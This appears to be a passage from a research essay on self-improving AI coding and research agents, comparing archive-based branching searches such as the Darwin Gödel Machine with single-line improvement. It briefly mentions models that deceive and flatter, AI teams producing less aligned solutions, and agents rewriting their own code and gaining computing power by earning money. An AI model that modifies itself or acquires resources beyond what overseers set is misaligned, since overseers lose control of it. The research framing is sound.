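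Making agents differ in ways that matter for research is harder. Two agents may describe the same plan in different words, or disagree because one is worse at the job. If making agents more varied also makes them less able, a developer has to weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose 100 agents produce normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between agents. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 raises the expected best result from about 1.8 to 2.4 above the average. The change is worthwhile only if it lowers the average by less than about 0.6.

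Competition may also reduce diversity. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, and every laboratory is trying to make its models more accurate. Variety in training and instructions could offset this, but a shortage of chips or a legal ban would stop every researcher on a team, however much they differed.

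## Experiments comparing one line of improvement with many

A team can also make its AI researchers differ by keeping several lines of development, each with a different starting point. Since 2025, several groups have tried this with AI agents that rewrite their own code or do small pieces of machine-learning research. Their results help show when extra lines are worth keeping. For the branching model to apply, though, an agent's success must also produce more offspring, and those offspring must not come at the expense of other agents.

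### The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The most detailed of these experiments is the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent mentioned earlier (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). It is named after a theoretical design in which an AI changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help, but it uses a test instead of a proof. Each agent is a language model plus a program that gives it tools and a way of working. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

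Every round of the search makes one new agent:

1. A formula picks a parent from an archive of saved agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own program, and this copy is its child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. Every child that can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

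Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds. By then the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The formula gives each agent a weight, and its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to that weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

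The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second to agents with few children. A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked.

Weak agents therefore keep some chance of reproducing. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that each scored worse than its parent. A search that extended only the top scorer would not have continued from either of them.

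### One line with and without a way back

Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so the full version scores 38.0% rather than 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always extends the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
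| Always extends the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the last row, the single line gained three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. This weak result may reflect the fact that this version could not return to an earlier agent. It kept the newest agent that could still edit code, however badly that agent scored. In the logs that He examined, a typical edit broke nearly as many tasks as it repaired, so the scores of a line that keeps every edit can be expected to drift up and down rather than improve steadily.

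The version that always extends the best agent so far is a fairer test, because after a bad edit it tries again from the last good version. It trailed the full version by about ten points on SWE-bench and eight on Polyglot. Eight points on Polyglot is only four tasks out of 50. But three runs of the full version on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its score was probably not a fluke. Saving old versions seems to account for most of the gap between the worst and best rows, and branching for the rest.

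A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the runs in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. It is unknown how the simpler versions would have performed with another $12,000. The full version had more agents to test, since 41 of its 80 children could edit code, compared with 26 of 80 in each of the cheaper runs. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and the most promising agents were tested on another 140.

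The third row shows how much the recursion contributed. When the original agent made every edit, the score still rose from 20% to 39%, which is 19 of the 30 points the full version gained. The other 11 came from agents that had become better at editing.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents mostly by their own scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a good score only weakly predicts good descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 in SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always extends the best agent so far.

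Their own system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose that agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 20 of 100, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 60 of 100. A has the better score, but its pooled success rate is 24% and B's is 58%, so the system will usually extend B. The choice is partly random, which gives agents with few results a chance. The pooled rate is a practical measure similar to Harris's lineage exponent, but it can count only the descendants that already exist. A new agent has none, so its pooled rate is at first just its own score.

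The pooled rate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best score among descendants. Wang and colleagues calculated this after removing the results most closely tied to the answer, and they gave more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the correlation falls to 0.51 and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rises to 0.41, so the gap is much narrower. On Polyglot, the gap remains wide with either weighting.

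All three systems then started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and had a budget of 800 tests, each of one agent on one task. SICA's best agent solved 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 34. SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 tests and left more than half of its budget unused. With gaps of two tasks, the ranking could easily be luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, a difference that is harder to attribute to luck. Some of that saving came from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

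These results support keeping agents with mediocre scores, but not keeping as many as possible, because the benefit comes from knowing which branch to extend.

### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared search methods on 22 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people try to build the best model for a given task. The individuals in this experiment are solutions to a competition, and the agent that writes them never changes. Each attempt had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and they measured success by how often the agent's solution would have earned a medal.

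Greedy search always works on the best solution so far. Tree search mostly extends promising solutions but sometimes extends neglected ones. Evolutionary search keeps a population of fixed size, picks parents in proportion to their scores and replaces the weakest solutions with the offspring. It sometimes combines two solutions, so some offspring have two parents.

The search method made almost no difference when agents used an earlier agent's instructions for drafting, repairing and improving solutions. Greedy search won medals in 39.8% of attempts with those instructions. Toledo and colleagues then wrote better instructions, which raised greedy search's medal rate by almost six points, to 45.5%. Branching through tree search added about two more points, for a rate of about 47%.

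The advantage of branching was clearer when Toledo and colleagues looked at errors in the scores. The agents guided their search by practice scores, but a hidden test decided the medals. Using the hidden test throughout the search would have raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search and 15 for greedy search. For the two methods that keep several branches, using it only to pick the final entry recovered the entire loss, because they had already found the better solutions but submitted the wrong ones. For greedy search, this recovered only part of the loss, because misleading scores had also affected which solutions it built on. Extra branches thus give some protection against unreliable evaluation, which can misdirect a single line.

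### Keeping or discarding one change at a time

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) published a much simpler system, Autoresearch. An AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise, so there is only one current version at a time.

In two days, the agent tried 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster (Fortune, 2026). Just under 3% of the experiments succeeded, and the average gain was about half a percent per improvement. At that success rate, a test that wrongly passed 3% of the useless changes would have accepted about as many useless changes as useful ones. The speed-up on the larger model suggests that the 20 changes helped as a group, though some may have contributed nothing. This simple run made steady progress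 without an archive.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of such a line with branching searches. They gave six research agents the same language model, the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, and ran everything three times. They later added a seventh agent of their own. They measured improvement on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the worst and best possible scores.

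| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | One line, then several branches once it stalls | 0.208 |
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | One line, keep or discard | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best solution, repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate lines that share nothing | 0.132 |
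| AIRA | Tree search, from Toledo and colleagues | 0.132 |

Karpathy's single line almost tied with the best of the other five. The tree search that did best for Toledo and colleagues came last here, but the model and tasks were different, and Zou and colleagues had removed each agent's own editor and supporting tools. Rankings of search methods evidently do not carry over well from one setting to another. AI Scientist v1 generates a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, so its lines are the closest in the table to independent families. It did poorly, but the separate lines may not be the cause, because the agents also differ in their instructions and in how they use earlier results.

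Zou and colleagues think the right method depends on how common improvements are. A single line can take many small improvements one after another, but it gets stuck when nearly every change fails, and a broader search then has a better chance. On one image-learning task, Autoresearch improved the result by 0.003 and AI Scientist v2 by 0.113. On a privacy task, Autoresearch gained 0.575 and the evolving population 0.032. The privacy task alone produces about three-quarters of the difference between the averages for Autoresearch and the evolving population, so those averages are a weak basis for comparing the two.

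AdaptiveSearch follows a single line until it stops improving, then branches from the best versions found so far. Its lead over the other agents is small, and Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing how those agents had done on the same 18 tasks, so it needs testing on new ones. The team also found no relation between the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and its final result. Agents did better when they moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions, which is some evidence against valuing diversity for its own sake.

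None of these comparisons varies only the number of lines. Xing and colleagues came closer with their geometry problems, where the best split of a fixed budget between rounds and variants also depended on the problem.

### Teams of automated researchers

Some experiments give AI agents a research problem and let them choose their own methods. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), agents looked for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, and found methods that worked for all ten. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. Earlier that year, the agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* also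 outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

These studies are good evidence that AI agents can do research that is easy to score, but they compare agents with people, not one agent with many. Anthropic has also described a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A team can do more work than one agent, so a result like this is evidence for many lines only if the team and the single agent have the same budget. Parallel agents may also waste some of their budget by repeating one another's work.

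Success did not lead to offspring in the work by Chen and colleagues either. The agents were copies of Claude that improved other, smaller models. Making a small model less deceptive did not add it to the team or speed up the next round of research.

### What the experiments left unchanged

For recursive self-improvement, the thing that improves has to be the thing that makes the next improvement. The experiments achieved this only in part.

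| System | What the search changed | What proposed the changes | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own program | The changed agent, with the same language models | 80 new agents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own program | The changed agent, with the same language models | 800 tests in the main comparison |
| Toledo and colleagues | Solutions to competitions | An unchanged agent | 24 hours per attempt |
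| Autoresearch | Code that trains a small model | An unchanged agent | Two days in Karpathy's run |

In the first two systems, the new agent edits its successor's tools, but the language model that both mainly rely on stays the same. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code and train a new model, and that they left this out because of the cost.

The Polyglot results suggest how much a search misses when it cannot change the model. Eighty rounds of self-editing raised the agent's score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. Putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the original agent gave 32.0% with no self-editing, and putting it into the improved agent added only 1.3 points. The improvements carried over far better on SWE-bench, where they raised the score with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. Still, a search limited to improving the tools may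 soon run out of gains.

Cost also limits what we can learn about laboratories from these archives. A branch in the Darwin Gödel Machine is a folder of code that costs a few hundred dollars to test, so keeping forty is easy. If every branch needed its own large training run, a laboratory could afford only a few, and the case for a single line with saved versions would be stronger.

### Who decides how many offspring there are

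The best evidence for keeping many branches is that weak agents sometimes had excellent descendants, and that single lines of improvement stalled on tasks where improvements were rare. These results give a developer reason to save weaker variants, but they don't imply that the variants multiply by themselves, as neutrons do in a chain reaction.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each round produces one child whether the archive holds one agent or forty. If the archive holds two childless agents that each solve 20% of tasks, the selection formula gives each a 50% chance of becoming the parent. If a childless agent that solves 50% joins them, its chance is 84% and theirs fall to 8% each. One agent's success therefore reduces the others' chances of having offspring, whereas branching models assume that individuals reproduce independently. Zhang and colleagues describe how one agent's innovation led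 to an "explosion of innovations" built on it, but each of those descendants used a round in which another branch could have had a child.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also limits the total number of agents. It makes a new agent only when the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run so far. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests and about 220 after 8,000, whether or not any agent improves.

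The finished archive contains the original agent and 41 working children, so the average number of working children per agent is 41/42, or 0.98. This average is uninformative because any tree that starts from one founder has one fewer child than it has members, which always puts the average just below 1.

There is one sign that improved agents reproduce more successfully. When they did the editing, 51% of attempts produced a working child, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did it. If every agent had two attempts, the mean number of offspring would be 1.03 for improved agents and 0.65 for the original, on opposite sides of the threshold of 1 above which a population grows. With three attempts, the means would be 1.54 and 0.98. With four, both populations would grow. Growth therefore depends on the number of attempts, which people chose, as well as on the quality of the agents.

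Some other systems, such as *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent*, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). But even an agent that rewrote the rule for choosing parents would only be dividing up a budget that somebody else had set. To test for free reproduction, an experimenter would have to let successful agents obtain more computing power through their own work, for example by earning money for completed tasks, and then record whether one branch's growth left the others with less.
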